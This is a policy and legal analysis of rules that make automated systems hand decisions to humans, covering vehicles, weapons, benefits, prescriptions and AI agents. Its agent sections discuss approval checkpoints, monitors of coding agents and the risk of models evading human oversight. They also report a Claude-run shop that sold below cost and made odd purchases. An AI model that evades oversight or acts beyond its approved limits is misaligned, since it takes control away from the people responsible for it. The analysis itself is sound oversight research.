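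Article 6(5) requires a person to review every match individually, and Article 7(6) bars the authorities from relying only on the automated processing for a decision that seriously affects someone. A high score cannot replace human review, just as it cannot replace the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches.

A Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's version of these rules, leading to the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), fundamental rights require limiting the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary.

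According to the judgment, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six of the software's matches were wrong. This is strong evidence for reviewing every match, but it doesn't show how many dangerous passengers the software missed.

The court also barred the units from producing matches with self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", according to the press release as reposted by IEU Monitoring. The court's main examples of what such a system may not change are the criteria and their weights.

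The court gave three reasons, the first based on the directive's wording. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that the court inferred the restriction from the requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined", which self-modifying criteria are not.

The court was also concerned that self-learning systems could make the individual review pointless. For example, an officer who knows that a passenger was matched because of a one-way ticket, a cash payment and a particular route can look for a return ticket in another booking, which may clear the passenger. If the software gives no reasons for the match, the officer has only the passenger's name and the match itself to review.

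The last reason is the passenger's right to go to court. Because AI can be opaque, it may be impossible to know why a program flagged a passenger, who then has little to challenge. The court required that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure.

The judgment interprets only one directive, which covers huge numbers of people under no suspicion. It also relies partly on the word "pre-determined", which appears in neither the GDPR nor section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code. The restriction therefore does not directly bind lenders or tax offices, although a court could apply the judgment's reasoning about review and legal remedies to them.

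The judgment also leaves unclear how much machine learning it excludes. Its wording targets systems that change themselves without human intervention or review. A unit could apparently let software search old cases for patterns and propose new criteria, if analysts reviewed each proposal before deciding whether to adopt it. But the argument about opacity applies equally to a neural network that engineers trained once and then froze, because an officer may still be unable to tell why it flagged a passenger. A frozen network is easier to reconcile with the court's wording than with its reasoning, so a unit that used one would take a considerable legal risk.

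The digital rights organisation Access Now argues that the restriction does not go far enough, because automated profiling can discriminate even if no self-learning system shapes the rules. A person can indeed easily write a criterion that mostly catches one ethnic group. But an auditor can test a fixed criterion on last year's passengers, and the result will still apply next month because the criterion will not have changed. The court also required the criteria to be non-discriminatory and to include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour.

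If the same restriction applied to lending, it would prohibit the self-adjusting threshold that fell from 0.90 to 0.80 in ten months. A floor of 0.85 would probably not make it lawful, because the software would still change how it sorts files above the floor without anyone reviewing the change. The lender could instead let the software propose a new threshold each month and have an employee approve or reject it after reading a sample of the files that would lose human review.

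### Decisions that only a person may take

Other laws specify which decisions a human must make. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers people, including the self-employed, who find work through platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

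Suppose an app asks drivers for a photograph at the start of each shift, and its software is 99.9% confident that the face is not the account holder's. If only low confidence triggered human review, the app would block the driver without it. Under the directive, the software may flag the mismatch, but a person has to decide whether to suspend the account. Article 10(5) makes no exception for urgent cases, so a company that wants to block drivers overnight needs someone on duty then.

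Without the reference to equivalent harm, a company could avoid the rule by leaving a driver's account open and having the software stop offering trips, which would cost the driver as much as a suspension. A smaller drop in offers is harder to classify, and the directive doesn't set a percentage at which a drop counts as equivalent harm.

Article 10(5) does not define how carefully the person must decide, but other provisions encourage care. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. The worker must receive written reasons by the day a restriction, suspension or termination takes effect, and can ask for a review. A manager who approves 200 suspensions in an hour will struggle to give reasons specific to each worker, though software could also draft the reasons.

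California has a similar rule for health insurance. Insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. The Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 1 January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary.

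The Californian rule specifies the reviewer's work more precisely than the European one. The clinician has to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An insurer whose software showed its doctors only a diagnosis code and a recommended denial would break the rule even if a doctor signed every letter.

The law is less clear on whether software may approve treatment alone. The prohibition on software lists only denials, delays and modifications, which suggests that automatic approvals are lawful. But the sentence that reserves determinations of medical necessity for clinicians is not limited to those actions. The reading that allows automatic approvals seems better, since the prohibition would hardly need to list three adverse actions if software could not approve anything either.

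The word "delay" could be read to cover referral itself. Suppose an insurer's software approves most requests for knee scans within seconds and holds the doubtful ones for a doctor, who gets to them four days later. A patient could argue that the software delayed the scan because the medical need was in doubt. The insurer would answer that the law requires a doctor's review and sets deadlines for it. That answer is good if the insurer meets the deadlines, but much weaker if it let the queue grow because waiting patients sometimes give up.

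### Outcome and uncertainty as triggers

Under these two laws, a decision goes to a person because of how it would affect someone. A trigger based on uncertainty can select very different cases.

The lender's 300 errors among doubtful applications and 180 among confident ones illustrate the difference. Suppose the software would refuse 3,500 of the 10,000 applicants, including 500 whose cases are doubtful. Suppose also that the doubtful errors are 150 wrong refusals and 150 wrong approvals, and that the confident errors are 80 wrong refusals (including the 45 caused by misread payslips) and 100 wrong approvals.

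| Trigger | Files for staff | Wrong refusals that reach staff | Wrong approvals that reach staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.9 | 1,000 | 150 of 230 | 150 of 250 |
| Every refusal | 3,500 | 230 of 230 | 0 of 250 |
| Either of these | 4,000 | 230 of 230 | 150 of 250 |

The outcome trigger sends every wrong refusal to a person, including all 45 payslip cases. It does so even if the confidence scores are useless, which is a great advantage because some models estimate their own reliability badly. It is also easy to enforce, because an auditor who finds one refusal without a reviewer has found a breach and does not need to understand the model. With a confidence trigger, the auditor would have to establish what the score was and whether it meant anything.

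The disadvantage is that the queue is three and a half times as long. Reviewers would also see 230 errors instead of 300, because wrong approvals no longer reach them. The outcome trigger protects applicants who are wrongly refused, so it does not help a lender worried about customers who cannot afford their loans.

Lawmakers therefore have to know which mistake they most want to prevent. This is fairly easy for a driver's account or a patient's treatment, because a wrongful suspension or denial harms one person, who may lose their income or health. It is harder for tax returns, where a mistake can cost either the public or the taxpayer money. That may be one reason German law combines a risk system with random selection and a field the taxpayer can fill in, instead of naming an outcome that triggers review.

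With an outcome trigger, errors are also rarer among the files reviewers open. Under the confidence rule, almost a third of those files contain an error by the software. If reviewers receive every refusal, only about one in 15 does, and a reviewer who has just confirmed 14 sound refusals may well confirm a faulty one too. The lender could still use the confidence score to allow more time for the 500 doubtful refusals, while requiring a proper reading of the other 3,000. It would have to hide the score from the reviewers, who might otherwise skim the high-confidence files, where the payslip errors are.

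## Vehicles, weapons and medicine: machines required or allowed to ask for a person

A car travelling at 130 km/h cannot wait for a person the way a referred loan application can, so regulators of automated vehicles have written rules on what the machine must do if it requests a person and nobody responds. The AI Act and the GDPR leave this largely open. The US military has a comparable rule for weapons. Utah allows a company's AI system to renew prescriptions on its own, with physicians checking fewer of them as the pilot program continues.

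### The transition demand

The most detailed rules cover cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver sits ready to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a technical standard from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions for approving their "automated lane keeping systems". The United Nations' record (2020) lists 57 parties to it. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes and stopping safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

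A system that reaches its limits issues a transition demand, which is a request that the driver take back control. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The system detects a situation it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings or a fault, or it approaches a known limit, such as the motorway exit on its route.
2. It warns the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film or other display unrelated to driving switches off. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime.
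3. After four seconds at the latest, it escalates the warning.
4. If the driver still has not taken over, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, though no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. The hazard lights come on and the car slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over while this is happening.

After a severe fault, the system may skip the wait and start the manoeuvre at once.

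For a limit known in advance, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. A car at 130 km/h covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². If the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins, the system must issue the demand at least about 520 metres before the exit.

The manufacturer mostly defines what triggers a transition demand. The documents it submits for approval must list the types of situation that lead to one, and the system must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand back control. Before the car can go on sale, an approval authority and its technical experts examine those documents and the manufacturer's safety analysis. They also test the car on tracks and roads, and simulate faults in the system to check how it reacts.

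The system must also check that somebody is there to respond. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If it still treats the driver as unavailable 15 seconds after a warning, it begins the transition demand. Article 14 does not expressly require a lender's software to check that its reviewers are at work before relying on them.

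Like the lender's confidence trigger, the transition demand depends on the system detecting its own limit. If the cameras mistake a line of tar for a lane marking and the software doesn't detect the mistake, the driver gets no warning. The regulation deals with part of this risk by separately requiring the car to brake or swerve in an emergency to avoid a collision, without waiting for the driver.

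### Responsibility before and after the demand

In Britain, the transition demand also determines when the person in the driving seat becomes criminally liable. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the user-in-charge. Under Part 2 of the Act, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. For example, she is not guilty if the car runs a red light while she is reading.

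The immunity no longer covers acts after the car has issued a transition demand and the transition period has ended. The requirements the government sets when it authorises the vehicle determine the length of that period. The Act requires the period to be long enough for a person to take over, and the car has to deal safely with someone who does not. If someone sleeps through the demand and the car stops in a live lane, they may still be prosecuted for the obstruction, even if stopping was the safest thing the car could do.

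Only a demand issued "in accordance with authorisation requirements" ends the user-in-charge's immunity, so a warning too quiet to meet them should not count. Her protection can also continue after the handover. If the car passes control to her while it is already speeding into a bend, she is not liable for the consequences unless her own driving afterwards falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

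Some of this is still to come, since the current official text from the UK Parliament contains provisions that are not yet in force.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, in the text published by Haufe, makes both the car and the driver responsible for noticing when the driver must take over. Section 1a requires a highly automated car to detect when this is necessary and signal it early enough for the driver to respond. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic but requires her to stay alert enough to respond. She must take over without delay when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the automated system no longer exist. If she ignores smoke coming from the bonnet, for example, the lack of a request from the car is no defence.

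Under the British immunity, a person may leave it to the machine to detect problems, much as a reviewer at the lender waits for files to arrive. The German driver has to notice some failures herself, which makes her closer to the overseer that Article 14(4) describes. The British rule is fairer to the individual, who cannot watch a road for hours with nothing to do, but it makes the quality of the trigger far more important.

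### Driverless vehicles and the technical supervisor

When a vehicle has nobody in the driving seat, another person must be available to help. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, explain the usual distinction between level 3 and level 4 automation. At level 3, the driver is expected to take over when the system reaches a limit. At level 4, the vehicle can put itself into a safe state if necessary.

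German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Each needs a technical supervisor, a human who can deactivate it remotely and approve certain manoeuvres but does not have to watch it constantly. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid white line, section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle to stop, propose a way round, and send the supervisor the data needed to assess the proposal. It may cross the line only if the supervisor approves, and it stays where it is if nobody answers.

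The wording the Deutscher Bundestag adopted defines a "minimal-risk state", which the vehicle enters by coming to a standstill in the safest possible place. Either the vehicle or its supervisor can initiate the stop. The vehicle must also stop this way if it reaches the edge of its operating area or loses its radio link. It must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people.

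Checks run in both directions in this arrangement, unlike at the lender. The lender's software can send a file to a reviewer, but nothing checks the reviewer's decision for serious mistakes. A lender could add a warning for, say, approvals that exceed an applicant's entire income, but a system that could block the reviewer's decisions would hardly be under human oversight.

A separate ordinance, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, covers the approval of the vehicles and their operating areas and sets duties for the manufacturer, the keeper and the technical supervisor. Checks continue after approval. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, criticises an overall inspection every 90 days and a compulsory test drive as disproportionate, because the vehicles constantly diagnose their own faults. Continuous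 diagnosis may well justify less frequent inspections, but it cannot replace them, since an inspection can find a fault that self-diagnosis misses.

Bitkom also objects to a rule that a vehicle in the minimal-risk state must leave the road without delay, and wants regulators to interpret it in line with the rules for ordinary vehicles. There is good reason for the rule, because a stopped vehicle may block an ambulance even if its passengers are safe. Even the minimal-risk state is therefore safe only temporarily and needs a person to end it.

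### Weapons that must stop or obtain input

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies a similar idea to the use of force. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous ones that engage only targets an operator has selected. Both kinds must complete an engagement within a timeframe, a geographic area and other limits that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

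Suppose an operator launches a drone to attack radar vehicles within a ten-kilometre square during the next 40 minutes. If it has found none by then, the directive requires it to end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. The directive sets no waiting time and doesn't need one, because the drone may not continue without a reply. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, the drone must end the attack.

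The boundary triggers this clause, regardless of how certain the drone is about its target. If the drone mistakes a bus for a radar vehicle inside the square after 20 minutes, the clause does not require it to consult anyone. Other parts of the directive address that risk through testing, legal review and the general requirement that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a human to approve each target. Jamming can also make the boundary ineffective, because a drone that misjudges its position may fly outside the square without detecting it.

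Before most autonomous weapons enter formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design includes the ability to stop or ask for a person. A second review takes place before the weapon goes into use. Its list does not repeat this check but calls for tests of performance under realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do. Software changes made after the initial operational tests must be tested further to ensure that critical safety features still work. A change to the algorithms, targets or environment that takes the weapon outside its earlier approval requires a new review, somewhat as a substantial modification does under the AI Act.

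Some operator-supervised defensive weapons, such as those that protect ships from missile attacks, are exempt from the senior review, though the duty to stop or ask still applies to them. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noted that the 2023 text added the geographic limit but weakened the standard of proof. The earlier version required measures to "ensure" that weapons behaved as intended, while the present one requires "sufficient confidence".

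Stopping can also be dangerous. If a ship's defences shut down because an attack outlasts the set timeframe, the next missile may kill the crew. The directive's glossary states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

The 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version, but a revision is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no update seems to have come out by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

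The memorandum does not mention the duty to stop or ask. It calls for faster adoption and for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders will find it difficult to tell how much changes in practice. Because the directive is internal policy and not a statute, the department can drop the clause without a vote in Congress.

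### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah instead agrees terms with one company at a time. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to do this.

The first such pilot for prescriptions began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a health technology company. The agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), lasts 12 months. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. If the system determines that renewal is appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, as the law firm Dinsmore explains in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

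Physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can prescribe that class on its own. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. Doctronic has also said that its system passes a case to a physician when its confidence is low. The company designed this trigger itself, and neither the 250 reviews nor the random sample depends on it.

Reviewing every early renewal tests the trigger better than reviewing only doubtful cases would. The first 250 renewals in each class include the cases that the system would later complete alone, so physicians can find errors it made with high confidence.

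These samples are small, though. If the system wrongly renews 1% of prescriptions in a class, a physician who spots every error would still find none among 250 renewals about 8% of the time. At an error rate of one in 1,000, she would find none 78% of the time. If the first stage covered only 100 renewals, she would find none about 37% of the time even at the 1% error rate. The later samples are therefore essential. A reviewer who checks 10% of renewals will eventually detect a common error, but by then the other patients with the same error will have received their medicine.

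Car makers must demonstrate most of their system's abilities before sale, whereas much of the testing in Utah happens on patients after approval. On 20 April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the reply that the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) sent the next day. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stressed, when explaining a similar agreement with another company, that such agreements do not endorse the technology. That fairly describes an experiment, but patients may well take the state's permission as a sign that the system is safe.

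If a physician doesn't answer a referred case, the risk to the patient depends on how much medicine they have left. Someone with a month's supply loses little by waiting a week, but a patient with diabetes whose supply runs out on Friday could be in danger by Monday, even though the system was being cautious when it refused to renew without a physician. A safer default would be to renew for a few days while the case waits, but then the system would be prescribing in the cases it was unsure about.

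### Whether decisions about people have a safe state

Under both the vehicle and weapons rules, people set limits before the machine starts. The machine loses its permission to continue when it reaches a limit, and it doesn't regain that permission if the human doesn't respond. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act uses the same idea when it requires that a system can halt in a "safe state". But when software makes decisions about people, halting may itself harm someone.

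Whether it does depends largely on what the person has while the case waits.

| Decision | The person's position during the wait | Does waiting protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a delivery worker's account | Keeps working | Yes |
| Stopping a monthly benefit | Keeps receiving it | Yes, unless the agency later demands the money back |
| Granting a first benefit | Has no payment | No |
| Offering a mortgage | Has no offer and may lose the house | No |
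| Granting a small consumer loan | Has no loan | Partly, because a short delay often does little harm |

The car analogy therefore works quite well for decisions that take something away. If software proposes to stop a benefit and no official responds, the payment can continue, much as the driverless vehicle stays put until the supervisor answers. The institution bears most of the cost and can reduce it by hiring more staff. There are exceptions, such as ride-hailing accounts. An account that stays open may let an impostor carry passengers, so the company needs someone who can respond quickly.

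No default is neutral in decisions about whether to give somebody something. For the applicant, a loan application waiting in a queue has the same effect as a refusal for as long as the wait lasts, although the lender might argue that the application is in a safe state because the software has not refused it. The lender also has less reason to hurry than a car maker does, because a stopped car annoys its owner immediately, while a queued application costs the lender only some interest.

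The delay can easily become serious. The lender's 1,000 referred files a month come to 50 a day over 20 working days. If both reviewers are away for a week, 250 files pile up. If they can handle at most 60 a day when they return, they clear only ten more than arrive, so the backlog takes another five weeks to disappear.

One remedy is to let an official's failure to decide in time trigger an approval but never a refusal. If an official has not decided on a first housing benefit within two weeks, the agency could start paying a provisional amount. Starting the payment would still be an automated decision and would need a legal basis under Article 22 of the GDPR. The agency would also need strict limits on reclaiming the money, given the harm that wrongful repayment demands did to Dutch parents. This remedy suits benefits much better than loans, since an automatic approval can leave a borrower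 with a debt they cannot afford.

For loans, a deadline is more promising than a default outcome. The lender could promise a decision within five working days and stop accepting new applications when its reviewers cannot meet that deadline. This would be equivalent to the rule that the car may not rely on a sleeping driver. Some people would be turned away, but they could apply elsewhere immediately instead of waiting in a queue that the lender cannot clear in time. The worst response would be to let software decide the surplus applications, as the Dutch tax administration does with surplus flagged returns, because a staff shortage would then remove human review when the most cases needed it.

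Other parts of the vehicle rules are easier to apply to lending. The lender's vendor, like a car manufacturer, could be made to declare the conditions its software can handle, including the payslip layouts it has tested. If the software detected an unknown layout, it would refer the file to a reviewer however high its confidence, so all 45 applicants with misread payslips would have reached one. An assessor could test this before the sale by submitting 100 files with unfamiliar layouts and counting how many the software referred, as testers simulate a fault in a car.

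Such tests are limited when applied to lending. Engineers can list most of the ways a lane marking might disappear, and a car that misses one is likely to cause an accident that people notice. Applicants' circumstances vary more than motorways do, and hardly anybody notices a wrong refusal. A lender that adopts the declared conditions and the tests will therefore still need to sample the decisions its system did not refer to a person, to find the conditions it forgot to declare.

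## How regulators treat AI agents that choose when to ask for approval

The lender's software makes one decision about each applicant, so a reviewer knows what to review. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal, and a person might approve every step, only the last one, or only those the agent asks about. Singapore, which has the most specific guidance on this choice, expects organisations and users, not the agent, to decide when the agent must ask. Britain's data protection regulator is still preparing its guidance.

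### A purchase in 40 steps

A company that needs 90 office chairs might leave the job to an AI purchasing agent. The agent finds 60 suppliers, rules out 54 that seem too expensive or too slow, and asks the other six for quotes. It compares the replies, drafts an order for €18,000, sends it and pays. The job takes about 40 steps, counting every search, message and form.

A person who approves only the payment can miss a much earlier step that settled the outcome, even though the payment seems the natural place for a human decision because money is hard to recover. Suppose the agent misread one supplier's delivery time as 60 days instead of six and ruled the supplier out, although its chairs cost €3,000 less. The manager approving the payment would see a sensible order from a reputable firm and no mention of the cheaper offer. Binns and Veale's foreclosure problem, in which an early automated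 stage rules out an outcome before any person is involved, therefore gets worse as the number of stages grows.

Having her approve every step would not help much. If the agent makes 30 purchases a day, she gets 1,200 requests, which take six hours and 40 minutes at 20 seconds each. She would probably soon approve them out of habit. If she approves only the payments, she gets 30 requests and can spend ten minutes on each, but she sees only the end of each purchase.

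An agent that asks for approval only when it is unsure would send her fewer requests, but confidence in single steps is a poor trigger for a long task. Suppose a purchase takes 40 steps and the agent gets each one right with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. It gets all 40 right with a probability of 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so about a third of purchases contain at least one mistake. Yet if the agent asks only when its confidence in a step falls below 0.9, it never asks. The trigger would have to use the agent's confidence in the whole purchase, and agents often get that kind of estimate badly wrong.

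### When Article 14 covers a purchasing agent

Article 14 of the AI Act usually does not apply to an agent that buys furniture from companies, because the article covers only high-risk systems and Annex III does not list such purchases. If the same agent screened freelance translators and chose whom to hire, it could well fall into Annex III's employment category, which includes access to self-employment. The vendor would then have to design it for effective human oversight, even though the company would be using similar software in a similar way.

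General-purpose agents are harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses. The provider must do so consistently in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material indicates that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The vendor of a general-purpose office agent might therefore have to meet Article 14 for the whole product, even though some customers use it only for low-risk tasks such as buying chairs.

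A customer can also bring a system into the high-risk category. If a customer takes an agent sold only for buying goods and uses it to select freelancers, the customer becomes the provider. Under the July 2026 amendments, the original vendor must then supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the vendor is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use.

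The rules on automated decisions seldom apply to purchasing either, because they protect people and most suppliers are companies. They can protect a sole trader, though. According to the law firm Wiggin, the British regulator's draft guidance gives "decision" a broad meaning, so it might cover an early step such as dropping a one-person workshop from the list of 60. The rules would still apply only if that step had a legal or similarly significant effect on the trader. Losing the chance to quote for one order probably doesn't have that effect, but exclusion from all of a major customer's orders might.

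### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to a release from its digital ministry, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the version updated on 5 June, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is guidance, not law, and starts from the view that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale.

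IMDA instead wants organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. It suggests placing them before or at:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments;
- atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
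- limits that users set for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The items on the list are suggestions. Read literally, they would require a manager to approve the chair agent's six requests for quotes as well as the payment, because the requests are communications. IMDA also describes a looser arrangement in which the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, for instance before a payment above a set amount. The company can therefore choose a payment limit as long as it can defend the amount.

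None of these checkpoints depends on the agent's estimate of its own reliability. Even the trigger for atypical behaviour needs someone to define what is normal, for example by flagging any chair that costs more than twice the usual price. IMDA's sample controls do include prompting an agent to summarise its understanding and request clarification before it proceeds. But IMDA favours fixed safeguards in the system over instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. An agent's judgement can therefore supplement the checkpoints but is a weak substitute for them.

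IMDA's framework also suggests denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. For example, if a supplier asks for payment in gift cards and the company has no rule about gift cards, the agent does not make the payment. With only a list of actions that require approval, the agent could usually go ahead with anything the list's author forgot to include.

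IMDA also recommends keeping each approval request short and clear while including useful information such as the risk or a confidence score. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification before the person approves or rejects. For complex actions, letting the person edit the agent's plan may be more productive. This would suit the chair purchase, because the manager could correct the delivery limit before the agent ruled anyone out.

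IMDA suggests checking whether human approval still works by tracking how often people reject or modify the agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people are approving actions without reviewing them properly, or that the agent is performing well. Response times help distinguish between these explanations.

One of IMDA's case studies concerns recruitment, which would be high-risk in the EU. The software company X0PA keeps human checkpoints at key stages, including shortlisting and final selection, so recruiters take part however confident the agents are. X0PA also trains recruiters to recognise cases the agents handle badly, such as candidates with unconventional careers or little recorded history. That training matters because a recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list may never see those candidates.

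### Britain and the European Commission

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on its early thinking about agents in January 2026. The report is explicitly not guidance, as the legal blog Inside Privacy points out. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* describes a person who authorises an agent to make purchases up to a certain amount and requires it to ask permission for larger ones. In another example, an organisation configures an agent to ask before it accesses certain personal information.

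In both examples a person sets the trigger, but the ICO presents these as controls that many agents already offer, not as legal duties. It also warns that agents may leave less opportunity for meaningful human intervention because they take more actions and make more decisions to reach a goal. An organisation whose agents make decisions about people would need to work out how a human can intervene effectively.

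The ICO has been firmer about who is responsible, stating in its report's summary that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson on 8 October: "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". A company could not defend an unlawful decision by showing that its agent chose not to ask for approval.

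On 29 May 2026, the ICO (2026) listed dedicated guidance on agentic AI among its plans for 2026/27. In October it called for evidence on six themes, including agents' security, logging and who counts as the controller. Its 30 questions covered matters such as tamper-evident logs and ways of identifying agents, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. For now, Britain has left open whether an agent can decide for itself when a person takes part.

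Gardhouse and colleagues cite two European Commission documents on how agents are classified. One is an FAQ that treats an agent as an AI system containing at least one general-purpose model, and the other is the draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Neither citation settles when an agent must stop for approval.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary code that helps providers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act, lists a model's capability to evade human oversight as a source of systemic risk. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that it offers little concrete guidance on how to address this risk and does not discuss oversight protocols or emergency stops. It therefore does not specify when an agent must ask for human approval, although a model's maker has much influence over how often an agent built on the model asks for help.

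### How a coding agent asks for permission

Software developers already use agents that stop to ask for approval. CodeBuddy, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can plan, write, test and deploy code from instructions in ordinary language. A case study in IMDA's framework sets out CodeBuddy's default rules.

| Action | Default | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | No approval | – |
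| Changing files | Approval | One session |
| Running a command on the computer | Approval | Permanently, for the project or command |
| Making a network request | Approval | Not specified |
| Using an external tool | Rules to allow, ask or deny, with a trust check when a tool server is first connected | Depends on the rule |

People fixed these triggers in advance by type of action, so the agent's confidence does not affect them. A user or organisation can loosen the defaults for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site, and Tencent advises stricter settings where the agent can access passwords or live systems. The deployer therefore chooses much of the oversight, as the lender does when it sets its threshold.

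How long an approval lasts matters as much as what triggers the request. If a developer permanently approves a command on Monday, that approval may cover hundreds of uses by Friday. This spares her the repeated requests, but she approved the later uses before she knew what they would be.

CodeBuddy therefore also monitors commands as they arise and can require fresh approval for a suspicious one, even if the developer has already approved that type of command. In Tencent's example, the developer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file. This is self-triggered review, because the software determines which action needs a person's approval. But the monitor only adds requests to those the developer's rules already produce. If it misses a dangerous command, the developer is no worse off than with the rules alone, unless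 she has relaxed them because she trusts the monitor.

The value of an approval also depends on whether the developer understands the request. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, such as by saying that a command will back up a database without changing it. This helps, but a developer who can't read the command has to trust the explanation. IMDA warns that people who have agents write their software may lack the expertise to review the result. Asking them for approval may therefore add little oversight.

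### Whether people can control an agent as Article 14 requires

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents. They think the abilities listed in Article 14(4) depend on a kind of control that is difficult to establish in practice. Overseers would need to follow an agent's behaviour in real time and be able to halt or reverse its actions. But agents can work much faster than people and may interact with other agents, and even experts have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions.

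They also question the usual emergency tools. Someone must specify beforehand which events trigger an automatic shutdown, which is often impossible when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, so the chair company can delete a draft order but can't take back a payment.

The opening example is also a purchasing agent. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, where it had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers competently but repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

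Most spending limits would have allowed the fish order because fish are cheap. A trigger based on uncertainty would have worked only if the model had registered uncertainty about the order. A rule requiring approval for any new category of goods would have caught it, but only if somebody had thought of the rule beforehand. This supports the argument about shutdown triggers, although the argument is weaker against a system that denies everything its rules do not cover.

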